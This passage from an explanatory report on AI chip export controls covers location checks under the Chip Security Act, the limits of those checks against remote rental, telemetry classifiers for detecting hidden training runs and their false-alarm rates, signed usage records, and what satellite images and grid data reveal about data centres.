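The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account. But Nvidia's work on its own location software makes Foster's account believable.

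Cost is a weak objection to location checks, since Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The higher figure is about the cost of four racks in INF Tech's Jakarta cluster. A more serious worry is that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors after the bill appeared, and that tracking requirements could make Huawei's chips more attractive. Buyers may suspect that a timing check involves a remote off switch or access to the data on the chip, although it requires neither.

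Estimates of how soon such a system could work also differ. IAPS has suggested that Nvidia might need as little as six months, according to Transformer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of location tracking as high but puts it two to four years away, and warns that current chips may not be secure enough. The estimates may differ partly because a system for enforcing a treaty between rival governments must withstand a state's attempts to defeat it, while one meant to make smuggling riskier can tolerate some cheating.

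According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the defence bill text released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not passed the bill by the next day.

#### A correct location and a remote user

The act would do little about renting. Every chip in INF Tech's cluster would pass a location check, because the chips are in Jakarta, where Indosat said they would be. The engineers in Shanghai send their commands over a separate connection, which does not affect the chips' replies to a landmark, so the result would be the same if the tenant were an Indonesian bank. The unsigned outline also lists the use of cloud chips in permitted countries as outside its scope.

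Location checks could still help to distinguish chip smuggling from the rental of chips outside China. If the checks showed that Megaspeed's missing chips were in Malaysia, investigators could stop looking for them in China and ask who was renting them.

### What is it running?

A cloud operator can learn something about a customer's work from billing records and from the power and network measurements it collects to keep its machines running, without opening the customer's files.

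The bill alone gives a rough estimate of a customer's total computation. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies calculate this for each customer, using the formula given earlier for training runs, and submit the result to BIS or accredited auditors. If a company cannot measure what share of their peak speed the chips achieved, it has to assume one. For 1,000 H100s training with 16-bit numbers for 90 days, assuming 20% gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and assuming 40% gives 3.1 × 10²⁴. The estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a university's experiments from a frontier training run, but not to enforce a precise limit.

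A total does not show what the work was. For that, an operator can look at how the chips are used:

- **Time.** A large training run keeps one block of linked chips busy day and night for weeks, apart from failures and restarts. Demand for inference usually rises and falls with the hours when users are awake.
- **Power.** Chips in a training run work in step, so their power use peaks at the same moments. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference.
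- **Network traffic.** Training produces heavy, regular traffic between chips but needs little contact with the outside once the data has arrived. Inference brings in a steady stream of questions and sends out answers.

These are tendencies, and training and inference can look alike. A company that processes millions of documents overnight may keep its inference chips as busy as a training run would. Reinforcement learning can look like inference because much of it consists of producing trial answers.

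#### Two experiments with classifiers

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then classified 30-second stretches of the readings using a random forest, a method in which hundreds of simple decision trees vote.

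The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other workloads as training. It also worked well on a GPU model that was new to it, which matters because Nvidia regularly releases new GPUs.

Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. The classifier averaged about 92% accuracy on types of disguise it had not been trained on. Its worst result was against a disguise that Rahman and Tajdari had designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, where it detected only 43% of the training. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because communication between the chips also revealed it. This is encouraging for large clusters, but the largest machine tested had eight GPUs.

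Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From these, a classifier separated training, inference and everything else with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power at the end of each step, when it updates the model's weights, than during the calculations before.

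They then tried four disguises, training a classifier on three at a time and testing it on the one left out. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the other 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised that lower figure to 98% or more. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. Someone who rents chips by the hour would pay for every extra day.

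None of these results comes from a working data centre with thousands of chips and many customers. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU and models of at most 21 billion parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari's five categories of training did not include reinforcement learning. The experiments make it likely that an operator could recognise an ordinary large training run, but they are much weaker evidence that it could catch a tenant that adapts its work to avoid detection.

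#### False alarms

Even with an error rate of about 3%, most of a classifier's alarms can be false if few jobs are training. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which gives one verdict per job. If 100 of the jobs are training, the classifier finds 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or 303 jobs, so only about a quarter of the jobs it flags are training.

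| Share of jobs that are training | Training jobs found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

Checking a job several times helps only if the errors are independent. An unusual inference job that looks like training in one check may look like training in every check. Requiring more confidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

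A better approach is to sort customers by size first. A cloud company that looks only at customers with more than 760 linked H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule, will have few jobs to check. A much larger share of those jobs will probably be training, so an alarm is more likely to be correct.

Even a correct alarm would not settle the legal question, because the November rule depends on where the tenant's parent company has its headquarters. Neither experiment tested whether the classifier could distinguish a system that selects videos from one that writes text, so it is also unclear whether such a classifier could help an operator apply the exemption for recommender systems.

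### Can a report be trusted?

The answer depends on who might be cheating. If a tenant is hiding its work from an honest operator, the operator can usually rely on its own readings. For this case, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls its own programs but not the machine's operating system. That is true of an ordinary cloud account but often not of a bare-metal lease, where the operator might have to rely on its electricity meters and network switches rather than on readings from the machine itself.

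If the operator is helping to conceal the work, as the Malaysian data centre helped its Chinese customer with the hard drives, a regulator cannot simply accept the operator's figures. Software under the operator's control reads the GPU's counters, so the operator could change the numbers or submit old ones.

Signed records are meant to prevent this. The chip or server would hold a secret key that its owner cannot read. At regular intervals, the device would record its identity, the time and its usage, add a fresh random number from the regulator, and sign the whole record. The regulator could check the signature with a matching public key. Any later change would invalidate the signature, and the random number would show that the record was recent.

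Recent Nvidia GPUs already include part of the technology for these checks. They contain keys for proving their identity and some facts about the software they are running, a process called attestation. Engineers have used attestation to demonstrate location checks on H100s. But Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design these protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which the owner of a data centre has.

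No chip yet provides the full signed usage record that Rahman and Tajdari's proposal needs. They list three missing parts: a way to read the counters without interference from the operator, a signed channel to the regulator, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, a secure processor physically protected against tampering. The processor could confirm limited facts, for example that a chip is in a permitted area, without revealing its exact location.

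Some researchers are trying to do these checks without trusted hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measures how quickly a GPU completes set tasks and uses its memory, but presents this as a supplement to attestation, not a replacement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, which would avoid fitting a device to every chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's external sensor also bypasses the operator's software, but an inspector would have to install it and make sure nobody moved it.

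Until signed records exist, auditors can compare documents from different companies. INF Tech's 2,304 chips provide about 1.66 million GPU-hours in 30 days and, at 2.1 kilowatts each, would use about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours if they ran continuously. If Indosat reported half that many GPU-hours but its electricity bill showed full consumption, it would have to explain the difference. Auditors could also check the reported hours against the customer's invoices. These comparisons would not catch small discrepancies or companies that falsify all their records together.

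Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already requires data centres in one of its approval programmes to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year. They suggest the same schedule for cloud companies' reports on their customers' total computation.

A signed record could prove that a particular chip had been used to train models for 90 days, but it would still not identify the customer, whose name would come from the operator's contract. If that contract named a shell company, the regulator would not know who ordered the work.

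### What can outsiders see?

Journalists and researchers can learn a good deal about a data centre without the owner's help. Satellite images show the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment and the electrical substation, and images taken over time show construction progress. A building permit may give the floor area and the number of backup generators. Grid connection documents often give the maximum power the site can draw, which is the best public clue to how many chips it could hold.

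A site with a 100-megawatt connection has between 59 and 91 megawatts left for computers after cooling and losses. That would run the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s at the low end, using H100s, and about 109,000 at the high end, using GB200s. Both figures assume that the halls are full and contain only AI servers. But a new building may stay half empty for a year, and a hall of ordinary cloud servers looks the same from above as a hall of AI servers.

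The electricity company's meter provides more information than satellite images because it records how much power the site actually uses and when. A steady load day and night is consistent with training, but also with many other kinds of computing. In a building with several tenants, the meter at the site boundary shows only their combined use.

Building permits and electricity contracts rarely name the tenant. The permit applicant is usually the landlord or a company set up for the project, and the electricity contract may name the landlord or the operator. A new tenant can take over a cluster without any change to the building, and a remote tenant never has to visit the site. When reporters have linked a site to a Chinese customer, the name has generally come from people or from documents such as a supplier's accounts.

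Another problem is that a cluster at the November rule's limit draws little power, about 1.1 megawatts with H100s or 0.6 with GB200s. That is roughly 1% of the 100-megawatt site's supply. Even INF Tech's cluster, at almost eight times the limit, needs only about 4.8 megawatts. Outside observation can therefore show where very large clusters might be and whether an operator's claims are physically possible, but it cannot show whether a particular data centre is over the limit.

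| Method | Question it answers | Who must cooperate | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Are the declared chips there? | Owner, and usually the host government | In use |
| Short-notice return of chips | Are randomly chosen chips still nearby? | Owner | Proposed; needs a chip register |
| Signal delay | How far from a known server can the chip be? | Chip maker and owner | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia's optional software in development |
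| Hardware fingerprint | Is this the chip that was registered? | Chip maker and owner | Tested on 24 H200s |
| Billing and usage records | How much computation did a customer use? | Operator | Records exist; regular audits proposed |
| Built-in GPU readings | Is the chip training a model? | Operator | Tested on machines with up to eight GPUs |
| External power sensor | Is the chip training, running a model or doing other work? | Operator, by admitting an inspector | Tested on one H200 |
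| Signed usage records | Are the reported readings genuine? | Chip maker and operator | Identity keys exist; signed usage readings proposed |
| Satellite images and permits | How large is the site, and is it finished? | Nobody for images; local authorities for permits | Available, with gaps |
| Electricity data | How much power can the site draw, and how much does it use? | Electricity company or its regulator | Connection size sometimes public; actual use usually private |
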